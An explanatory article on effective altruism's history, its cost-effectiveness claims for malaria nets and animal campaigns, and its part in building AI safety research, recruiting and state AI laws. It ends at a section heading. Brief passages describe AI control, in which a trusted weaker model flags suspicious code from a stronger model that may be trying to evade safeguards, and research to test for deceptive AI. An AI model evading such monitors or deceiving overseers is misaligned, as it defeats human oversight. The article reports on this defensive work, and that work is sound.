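# Effective altruism and AI safety: its record and its reputation

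## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to work on AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most, and the movement of people who pursue it. The movement took shape between about 2007 and 2012, mostly around Oxford University and among young professionals in the United States. It began with global poverty and later took on farmed animals and the risk of global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. This has drawn political attention to a fairly small movement. In September 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described a series of Trump administration officials attacking EA by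 name.

### The drowning child

Most effective altruists trace their ideas to a short 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wrote it while poverty, a cyclone and a civil war were driving at least nine million people in East Bengal from their homes. Hearing the essay's central example is a turning point for many young members, according to Levov (2026) in *Getting Good*.

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He adds the principle that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Few people would dispute that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. The principle makes no exception for distance, so it applies equally to a stranger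 ten thousand miles away. Singer grants that a helper may judge a neighbour's needs better than a foreigner's, but he thinks relief workers on the spot have removed most of that advantage.

He also denied that the duty to help shrinks when many other people could help. Singer argued that even if £5 from every comfortable person would be enough to look after the refugees, one person may owe more than £5, because the others don't actually pay.

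Singer's harsh conclusion is that buying new clothes to look well dressed is wrong when the money could go to famine relief. Most people would call it merely ungenerous. Singer also held a stronger version of the principle, that people should keep giving until giving more would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. He answered the complaint that ordinary people will never live like this by arguing that what people find possible depends a lot on what those around them do and expect.

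### From charity ratings to a movement

In the 2000s, readers whom Singer had persuaded to give found it hard to work out where to send their money. GiveWell's *Our Story* describes how eight friends in finance tried to research charities in their spare time and asked private foundations to share what they knew, but were refused. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell to do the research full time. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP, in an explainer that The Standard carried in autumn 2026, that existing attempts to rate charities looked at things like overheads and executive pay. GiveWell instead wanted to know how much good a charity did.

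The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. He estimated that if he earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, his donations could cure about 42,000 people over his career. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young and the philosopher William MacAskill. Its members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, a commitment now known as the 10% Pledge. In the first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million.

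MacAskill and Ben Todd extended the idea from money to careers in 2011 with 80,000 Hours, which is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. A popular strategy early on was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The two Oxford groups needed a shared legal body to employ staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not meant the Centre to have a public presence, but the name caught on.

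Comparing charities like investments has always bothered some people. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk objected that many donors give out of religious faith or love of their home town, so telling them that malaria nets do more good per dollar doesn't address their reasons for giving. MacAskill agreed that people give for many reasons. He asked much less of them than Singer had, arguing only that wanting to improve the world, including the lives of people far away, should be one of those reasons, especially for anyone comfortably off in a rich country.

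### Choosing a cause, with numbers

Effective altruists compare whole problems as well as charities. The usual tool is a framework that came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that an extra dollar or worker does into three factors, which multiply together:

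- Scale: how much better the world would be without the problem.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: what fraction of the problem would go away if the effort on it doubled.
- Neglectedness: how little effort goes into the problem now, and so how large a proportional boost one more dollar or worker provides.

Neglectedness matters because early donors take the best opportunities. In the 2000s, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 money, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. Large funders have since funded most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

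At roughly $3,000 per life saved, a donor could spend $100 million on antimalarial medicine and save about 33,000 people. A research programme that cost the same and lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 would almost certainly make no difference. But because about 8 billion people are alive, it would save 80,000 lives on average, more than the medicine would.

If the research were ten times less effective, it would save 8,000 lives on average, far fewer than malaria medicine. But if humanity's survival would lead to another 80 billion people, and their lives count too, the research would save 88,000 lives on average, which is again more than the medicine.

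The result therefore depends on whether future people count, which is a moral question, and on how much the research lowers the risk. The figures above are invented, but real estimates also rest on weak evidence, since nobody can run a trial on extinction. 80,000 Hours admits that where a problem needs new techniques, tractability scores usually come from judgement calls. Its scoring table treats a 0.01% cut in extinction risk as equal to saving 10 million years of healthy life every year. It describes exchange rates of this kind as extremely uncertain and says its choice of yardsticks is not fully up to date.

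Even so, the reasoning had large consequences. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations* records that 80,000 Hours applied the framework to ten areas in 2016. Under its baseline assumptions, risks from AI ranked first and health in the developing world ranked last, with AI rated more than a thousand times as promising.

### Longtermism, the rationalists and AI

The view behind those 80 billion future people is longtermism, which holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents argue, roughly, that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go, or whether they live at all.

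The last step is the shakiest, because hardly anyone can predict what an action today will do in a thousand years. This is one reason longtermists focus on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's future. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it matters to every later generation, and nobody has to predict what those generations will be like. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that delays in developing technology could prevent an astronomical number of future lives, and he proposed judging long-run welfare mainly by existential risk. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, on the importance of shaping the far future, persuaded more of the movement.

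Effective altruism's focus on AI came largely from the rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity. The Standard describes the two movements as overlapping heavily in membership and ideas. They were meeting in person by 2013, when a week-long summit near San Francisco brought together staff from GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of superhuman AI, drew many more effective altruists to the subject.

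When did AI become a leading cause? It depends whose priorities one looks at:

- Ordinary members moved slowly. In the first community survey, in 2014, 71% supported work on global poverty, as the EA Forum history reports, though 54% already supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. By the 2024 survey, AI had drawn level with global health at the top.
- The career advisers at 80,000 Hours had AI in first place by 2016.
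- Open Philanthropy began moving towards existential risk from about 2014. By 2022 longtermism and existential risk took 34.3% of the movement's funding.

People can also worry about AI without being longtermists. In the first version of the comparison above, the research came out ahead even when only people alive today were counted, and anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few decades can reason the same way. The 2024 survey doesn't clearly show how many do. Respondents who rated AI highly wanted to give much more to "longtermist" causes, but that option's label also included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about the next ten years might well have chosen it.

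### Philosophy, people, organisations and donors

"Effective altruism" can refer to at least four different things, and a lot of the argument about it goes wrong by sliding between them.

- The philosophy is a set of ideas about how to do good. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, describes an intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical project of acting on the answers. His definition says nothing about how much anyone must give, so a person can accept it and reject Singer's strict duty. Longtermism is a further view that someone can also take or leave.
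- The people are those who call themselves effective altruists. They need not agree with the philosophers' wording: in a 2017 survey that MacAskill cites, 56.5% thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation, and 37.7% as an opportunity.
- The organisations include GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, along with many later ones. Their ties to the label vary. Hassenfeld and Karnofsky endorsed the Centre's definition as individuals, but MacAskill notes that this did not commit GiveWell or Open Philanthropy.
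- The donors are the people whose money pays for the work. The largest are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures teamed up with GiveWell in 2011. That partnership grew into Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who later went to prison for fraud, was another.

Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another. A survey of members is a poor guide to what Moskovitz will fund, and a donor's crimes don't refute an argument about malaria nets, though they may reflect on the people who trusted him. Some cases are hard to place. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, but many of the people around him have ties to it.

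### Who the members are

Effective altruism has no leader and no formal membership. The Centre for Effective Altruism organises conferences and supports local groups, and Giving What We Can counts the people who have taken its pledge, but anyone can adopt the label without asking either organisation. A 2019 estimate put the community at between 4,700 and 10,000 people, about 2,300 of them highly engaged.

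The best data on them comes from a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. The latest edition, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. The researchers cannot tell how representative the sample is because there is no membership list to compare it with, and they suspect that less engaged people were less likely to answer.

With that caveat, the respondents come from a narrow part of society. Forlini reports that 68.8% are men, 75% are white and 70% lean left, with an average age of 32.4. Another 4.5% lean right, and 7.3% call themselves libertarian. Of those who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. A quarter are vegan. The community is also getting older. The average age was 27.4 in 2014, and undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024.

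Effective altruists' priorities are more mixed than the movement's current reputation suggests. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk as a top or near-top priority, and about 70% did so for global health and poverty. When asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents on average gave 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to animals.

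The answers vary far more with involvement than with age or sex. Highly engaged respondents would put 38.9% into longtermist causes and 29.6% into near-term help for people, while less engaged respondents would put in 29.7% and 45.8%. The highly engaged are also much more likely to work full time on a cause (42.4% against 11.7%), so the people doing the movement's day-to-day work probably care more about AI than the larger group who mostly give money.

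## What has it achieved for global health and farmed animals?

Effective altruism's defenders base much of their case on the people it has saved from malaria and other diseases that are cheap to prevent. The numbers come mostly from GiveWell, which reports on a page updated in October 2026 that it has directed more than $3.5 billion to the programmes it recommends. It estimates that the money it directed from 2009 through 2025 will prevent over 430,000 deaths. GiveWell bases this estimate on how many deaths each grant should prevent, not on a count of survivors, and some of the nets it has paid for have not reached anyone yet.

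Singer has published two versions of an older total. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a newspaper column from autumn 2026, he wrote that donors had given over $2.6 billion to the organisations GiveWell recommends, and that these donations would save more than 340,000 lives. A post in his name on his newsletter, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), gave the same number of lives for $1.4 billion in donations.

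According to GiveWell, about $1.4 billion of the $2.6 billion it had recommended went to its current Top Charities, the four programmes with the strongest evidence and track record. The figure of 340,000 lives saved covers only that $1.4 billion, which makes the cost about $4,100 per life. Dividing the full $2.6 billion by 340,000 would wrongly give about $7,600. The newest totals for money and lives don't match either, because the $3.5 billion includes money from 2026 and programmes whose main aim isn't to prevent deaths.

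The movement's share of the credit for this is unclear. More than 160,000 people have given through GiveWell or on its advice, many times the number who call themselves effective altruists. But the largest single donor has been Coefficient Giving. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) credits the grantmaker's own past funding with saving over 100,000 lives, based on GiveWell's estimates.

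### From a bed net to a life saved

An insecticide-treated bed net costs about $6 to provide, but GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life with nets at about $5,500. Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it, so a donor has to pay for many nets to prevent one death.

In December 2024 GiveWell granted $96 million for nets in four African countries, and a year later it published a worked example of its reasoning. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, named after the charity that buys the nets, follows an imaginary $1 million spent in Nigeria:

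1. Getting one child under five to sleep under a net costs about $20.20, since older people use many of the nets and some nets go unused. The $1 million therefore reaches about 49,500 young children.
2. About 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway. That leaves about 38,500.
3. Each net gives about 1.2 years of effective protection, or 46,200 child-years in all.
4. Malaria kills an estimated 0.68% of young children there each year, so about 314 of these children would have died.
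5. Nets prevent about 55% of those deaths, which is about 173 children. GiveWell, using unrounded inputs, gets about 170, or $5,875 per child.

GiveWell bases the effect in the last step mainly on a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical evidence) that pooled 23 randomised trials of nets. It estimates from this evidence that full, effective coverage would cut young children's malaria deaths by 68%, but uses a lower figure, 55%, for the Nigerian campaigns.

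Saving these children's lives accounts for only half of the benefits in the model. Another 20% comes from preventing deaths among older people, and 30% from the higher incomes that children may earn later if they avoid malaria. To add these benefits together, GiveWell compares each with giving the same money to poor households. Saving the young children's lives alone makes nets about 6 times as good as cash, so all the benefits together make them about 12 times as good.

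GiveWell then adds 53% for other benefits and downsides, takes off 4% for factors specific to the charity, and takes off 15% because its grant may displace money that other funders would have spent on nets. These adjustments raise the estimate from 12 to about 15 times as good as cash (12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85). GiveWell's final cost estimate is about $4,300 per life saved.

The adjustments raise the result by about a quarter. The malaria death rate matters even more. GiveWell's middle range for it is 0.34% to 1.02%, and across that range the result goes from 7 to 22 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. The low end is just short of the 8 times that GiveWell required of grants at the time. GiveWell's staff admit that their sources on malaria deaths disagree and that they don't fully understand why.

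The other Top Charities come out at similar prices. These are averages for grants from 2022 to 2024, as GiveWell calculated them:

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child | $3,500 |

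The cost of saving a life varies a lot around the averages. In March 2024, GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, for 92 million malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that half of those nets would not have been distributed without the grant and that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, or one per $4,100. Before making the grant, GiveWell tried to check its estimates for nets against actual results by using a national household survey to compare children born just after a net campaign with children born just before one.

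Child mortality was 16% lower after net distribution campaigns, according to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*. That is close to the effect GiveWell's model implies, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the campaigns had no effect. The evidence that nets reduce mortality still comes mainly from trials. The survey was more informative about how quickly nets wear out. More than 80% of infants slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50% did two years later, and perhaps 20% did after three years. GiveWell is therefore paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces.

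GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million directed that year, which is expected to save about 86,000 lives, and forecasts that grants may approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. But the best opportunities get funded first. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its bar for funding from 8 to 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, so the next dollar will probably do less good than the average past one.

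### The 10% Pledge

Giving What We Can had 64 members in its first year. Its running count, in *A powerful community of effective givers*, is now 11,476 people with a lifetime 10% Pledge and 1,819 with a trial pledge. Together they have given $396 million through their pledges. About 1,100 of the lifetime pledgers joined in 2025, according to *announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026).

People who took Giving What We Can's pledge gave more than $50 million in 2024 alone, which the group's *August News* says is enough to save over 10,000 lives. That would be about right if every dollar went to charities like those GiveWell recommends, but pledgers also give to help animals and reduce catastrophic risks.

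It is much harder to find out how many people keep the promise. In its evaluation of 2023 and 2024, Giving What We Can found that 59.4% of pledgers recorded donations on its platform in their first year, but only about 30% were doing so five years after they started. Recording is optional, and staff know that many of their most engaged members don't do it. However, when they surveyed pledgers who don't record, they found no meaningful sign that most were still donating. A staff member wrote in the comments that the organisation has no reliable estimate of how many people fulfil the pledge. A large share have probably lapsed, unless many of those who don't record their donations are still giving.

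Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* estimates that the average new pledger will give about $100,000 over a lifetime. It attributes $15,000 of that to the organisation's work, after discounting for delay, gifts to less effective charities and money people would have given anyway. By the same method, each dollar the organisation spent in 2025 produced about $7 for highly effective charities. The estimate for 2020 to 2022 was $30, before pledge growth slowed, costs rose and the organisation got better data on how many pledgers drop out.

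### Hens out of cages

Animal campaigns reach far more individuals per dollar, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The best known are the corporate cage-free campaigns. A conventional American cage gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals ask supermarkets, restaurant chains and food makers to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and threaten them with bad publicity if they refuse.

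By the mid-2020s, companies had made more than 2,000 cage-free pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that runs many of the campaigns, found that companies had met roughly nine in ten of the pledges that had come due. This is the campaigners' own tally, relies on what companies report, and counts a small restaurant chain's pledge the same as a giant supermarket's.

According to US Department of Agriculture figures, the cage-free share of American laying hens rose from roughly one in ten in the mid-2010s to about 40% in 2024, an increase of tens of millions of birds. Not all of this increase is due to cage-free campaigns, since California and Massachusetts also restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens.

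In *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent* (2019), Saulius Šimčikas of Rethink Priorities based his estimate on campaign spending, the number of birds each pledge covered and guesses about how many companies would follow through. The estimate includes campaigns for meat chickens as well as hens. It counts the years of life affected but does not measure how much better those years become.

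Even at the low end of 9 years per dollar, $5,000 affects 45,000 years of chicken life. The same money given to a GiveWell charity saves about one child, who might live another 60 years. The campaign would then do more good if the reform improved a year of a chicken's life by more than about 1/750 of the value of a healthy human year.

Whether it does depends on moral weights, which are estimates of how much an animal's welfare counts compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities published the most widely used set in 2023. It looked at behaviour and biology for signs of how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can be, and allowed for the chance that the animal feels nothing. Its median estimate for a chicken was about 0.33 of a human's range, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.87.

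With the middle estimate of a hen's moral weight, leaving the cage only has to improve her life by 0.4% of her welfare range to beat the GiveWell charity. With the lowest estimate, the improvement has to be two thirds of her range, which is implausible for a change of housing. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the moral weight, which no trial can settle.

### Shrimp

The same reasoning led some effective altruists to work on shrimp welfare. People farm hundreds of billions of shrimp each year, and workers often kill them by leaving them to suffocate or putting them in icy water. The Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity founded in 2021, gives producers free electrical stunners meant to knock shrimp unconscious before slaughter. In return, each producer agrees to stun a minimum number of shrimp, typically 120 million a year per machine. The charity estimates that the program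 reaches more than a thousand shrimp a year for every dollar spent.

The programme depends on two uncertain claims, one of which is that shrimp can suffer. A 2021 review for the British government, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs but much less in the family that includes most farmed shrimp, partly because few scientists have studied them. Rethink Priorities' middle estimate of a shrimp's welfare range was about 0.03 of a human's, with an interval from zero to above one.

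The benefit to shrimp also depends on the stunning machines working. A badly set stunner might paralyse a shrimp without making it unconscious, and researchers have few ways to tell the difference. Stunning also changes only the last minutes of a shrimp's life. Supporters reply that the numbers are so large, and the cost per animal so small, that even a modest chance of preventing suffering is worth funding. In a 2026 memo, the White House accused the movement of "putting shrimp over families".

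### Objections to the health record

The philosopher Leif Wenar made one of the best-known attacks in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a 2024 *Wired* essay. He argued that aid harms people as well as helping them, and that GiveWell advertises the lives it saves but is much less open about the harms. Some harms are hard to measure, such as governments doing less for their citizens when foreign charities step in.

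Critics of bed nets often point out that some people fish with them or don't use them at all. In *How Much Money Saves A Life?*, Ozy replies that the Against Malaria Foundation checks and finds 75% to 90% of recipients using their nets, that GiveWell's model already allows for non-use, and that there is no evidence that treated nets harm fish stocks. The Congolese survey suggests that use falls well below 75% as nets age, though GiveWell's estimates also allow for wear.

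Wenar has a point about openness. In the Nigerian example, GiveWell combines downsides and extra benefits into a single 53% increase, so readers of the summary can't see how large it thinks any harm is. But harms that kill children would show up in studies of overall child mortality, and only a great many of them could offset the deaths that nets prevent. Slow political harms are harder to dismiss, and GiveWell is unsure whether other funders will come to rely on its grants and plan around them.

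Stephen Moore, a former economic adviser to Donald Trump, goes further in a column that Hot Air carried, arguing that charity often breeds dependency. His examples are climate spending, coercive population control and the ban on the pesticide DDT, but these provide little evidence about malaria nets.

Others doubt that anyone can estimate the cost of saving a life to within a few hundred dollars. GiveWell agrees, and rounds its published averages up to the nearest $500. Its own reviewers found more serious problems. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* describes inconsistent assumptions about later income, which had made up anywhere from 10% to 40% of a charity's benefits, and implausible assumptions about indirect deaths. GiveWell has fixed both, but has made little progress on simplifying the underlying models.

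In 2022 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each analysed a sample of the other's grants, and Coefficient Giving settled on a conversion factor of just 1.18 between their methods. This similarity is mildly reassuring, but the two are close partners with similar approaches, so they may make the same mistakes.

Credit is also disputed. Scharpf (2026) points out in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* that development economists such as Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered the use of randomised trials against poverty before the movement existed. This is true, and effective altruists did not invent cost-effectiveness analysis either. Their main contribution was to get far more money to the programmes that did well. They share the credit for that with other funders. In the Congo, for example, GiveWell expects the Global Fund, the largest malaria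 funder, to pay most of the cost of distributing its nets.

The hardest objection to answer is probably the political one, that charities can hand out nets for decades without changing the governments, trade rules and aid budgets that keep people poor. GiveWell funds some policy work and advice to governments, and in 2025 it spent $53 million on urgent needs after cuts to foreign aid. But Singer's newsletter cites research that the American cuts have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. If so, one government's decision may have caused about as many deaths as GiveWell expects to prevent with all the money it directed from 2009 through 2025. Preventing such a decision could do more good than handing out nets, but nobody knows how to estimate what a dollar spent on trying would achieve.

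## What has it built in AI safety?

AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell's cost of saving a life, but the people who work on it can be counted. In 2022 about 400 people worked full time in the field, 300 on technical research and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. These estimates come from adding up the staff of known AI safety organisations, so they miss academics who work on safety under another name and most Chinese groups. They probably also count too many people at broad institutes that spend only part of their time on advanced AI.

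Research output has grown much faster. In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers at the three main machine learning conferences were about AI safety. At the first two of those conferences held in 2026, 999 of the 11,979 papers were, or 8.3%. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the boundary of "safety" is fuzzy.

Effective altruists can't take direct credit for most of this growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known safety organisation, training programme or funder behind them. In 2026 only 150 of 954 had one, even counting company labs such as Google DeepMind. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT made chatbots famous, and many researchers would probably have turned to these problems then anyway.

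### Research groups

Redwood Research, founded in 2021, came directly out of the movement. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), the former journalist Dylan Matthews recalls meeting its founder, Buck Shlegeris, at an effective altruism conference in 2015, when Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal. Redwood's best-known idea is AI control, which means designing safeguards that work even if an AI model is trying to get around them. In its first experiments, a weaker model that the researchers trusted read code written by a stronger one and passed the most suspicious pieces to people to check.

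The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco has looser ties to effective altruism. In his first year of college, its co-founder Dan Hendrycks chose AI over a career in financial trading on the advice of someone who later joined Open Philanthropy. In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Open Philanthropy was already ending its funding. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a final grant of $1.9 million, enough for about a year.

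The movement often funded university work led by established academics. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. He gave AI safety a respectability that a young movement couldn't. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. It was much closer to effective altruism and shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute closed in 2024.

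Governments and companies now employ many of the field's researchers. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute had roughly 50 technical safety staff, Anthropic 40 and Google DeepMind 30, compared with about 10 at Redwood. Some of these researchers entered the field through effective altruism, but nobody has published a reliable count.

A commenter called Henry argued under Matthews's essay that companies would have done this research anyway, because customers don't want a product that nobody understands. He has a fair point about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Chris Olah, who by Matthews's account more or less founded its main branch, was already at Google in 2015. Interpretability is now the largest safety topic at the big conferences, with 657 papers since 2019.

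Control has only nine publications in the count, which leaves out the preprints and blog posts where much of that research appears. But the low number also suggests that few people outside Redwood's circle were working on control, so the movement probably made more difference there.

### How people enter the field

Some of the movement's funders think its recruiting has mattered more than its research. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya writes that when she joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, its grants for recruiting and training seemed to do several times as much good as its technical research grants. She thinks the gap has since narrowed.

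In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without a list to choose from, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
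| William MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 4% |
| MATS, a research fellowship | 2% |

These figures probably exaggerate the movement's role, because a funder chose the respondents to evaluate its own grants. Open Philanthropy said of the 2020 version that it expected to have missed many people because neither its staff nor its advisers knew them well. Local groups came up in 42% of responses to that survey, according to *Why EA Community building*.

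Marius Hobbhahn is a good example of how the influences add up. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* during his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and in 2022 he got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which the movement runs. In early 2023 he joined MATS, where he concluded that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. He then started Apollo Research to test for it.

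MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months, began as a side project of Stanford students. It received more than $15 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 46% replied. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of these 72 respondents were working on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) or control. If none of the other alumni were doing such work, the share among all those surveyed would be 36%.

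Some MATS alumni go on to build more powerful AI. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three who were working on capabilities, two of them at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A larger survey in 2025 drew 123 replies, though *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these came mostly from engaged and successful alumni.

The broadest figures come from *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Another 4.5%, around 30 people, worked at the leading AI companies but outside their safety teams. Clay calls his results directional. He worked quickly, had no formal definition of AI safety work, and could only find people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn.

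None of this shows how many of them would have gone into AI safety anyway. A fair test would compare people a programme narrowly accepted with people it narrowly turned away, and these surveys have no such comparison group. The stories in Asya's essay suggest that programmes do change careers. Max, for example, had worried about AI since high school but didn't know that anyone worked on the problem. He went to a weekend retreat, stayed in California for six weeks to help teach a Redwood course, and eventually got a job in the field. But Asya asked people whose careers she admired, and nobody collected stories from those who attended a retreat and then went into other work.

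The programmes probably make less difference now than they did ten years ago. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, notes that some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares, so talented people have reasons to join without any moral argument. He adds that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. 80,000 Hours has also shifted towards AI safety. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, describes the organisation's focus as helping people make AI go well.

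### Officials and laws

In 2021 Open Philanthropy launched a fellowship to bring people with technical knowledge into American government, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service took it over the following year. Horizon trains its fellows and supports them while they work in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has used this model to send scientists to Congress since 1973.

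Horizon focused on AI and biotechnology and started just before Congress became interested in AI. In 2023 Politico reported that its fellows were working on AI policy in influential congressional offices. Horizon says it doesn't direct what fellows do there. It has put technically trained people into offices that had few of them, but there is no good evidence that any particular law would have turned out differently without them.

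The movement also funded think tanks. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in 2019, mostly with money from Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency, and several of the center's staff later joined the Biden White House. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, trains many of the field's policy researchers. Clay found 118 of its alumni, more than from any other fellowship except MATS.

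The clearest effects on law are in the American states. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns.

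Three groups sponsored SB 53. One was the Secure AI Project, whose co-founders include the longtermist philosopher Nick Beckstead. The other two, Encode and Economic Security California Action, have separate origins. Democratic legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's RAISE Act, and AI safety groups campaigned for it too. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after changes that brought it closer to California's law.

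Both states would surely have passed AI laws without effective altruists. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI laws in 2024, on subjects like deepfakes. The safety groups probably changed what the laws were about. SB 53 deals with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Few state legislators were thinking about such incidents before these groups lobbied them.

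### Tests and safety frameworks

SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which most leading companies were already doing. A framework sets out the precautions a company will take once its models can do harmful things, such as hack a business or help someone build a biological weapon. The frameworks depend on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do these things.

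In September 2023 the evaluation group METR described the basic components of what it called responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic published the first one that month. By February 2025 the list in METR's *Updates* included policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR's December 2025 review covered twelve companies, according to Longterm Wiki.

Others did a lot of the work. Security researchers had long attacked systems to find their weaknesses, and the AI companies' own staff wrote their safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to promise to publish such a framework. People in the movement contributed the idea of linking precautions to an AI system's measured abilities, early enough for companies and governments to copy it.

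Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, credits effective altruists with getting people to worry about AI. At an effective altruism conference, he told AFP that nobody would take the issue very seriously today "without those pioneers" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Henry points out that *2001* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous AI a familiar idea decades ago, but the films gave companies nothing to test. Brandes still goes too far, since some of what AI agents did in 2026 would have worried people even without a warning.

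### METR, from side project to examiner

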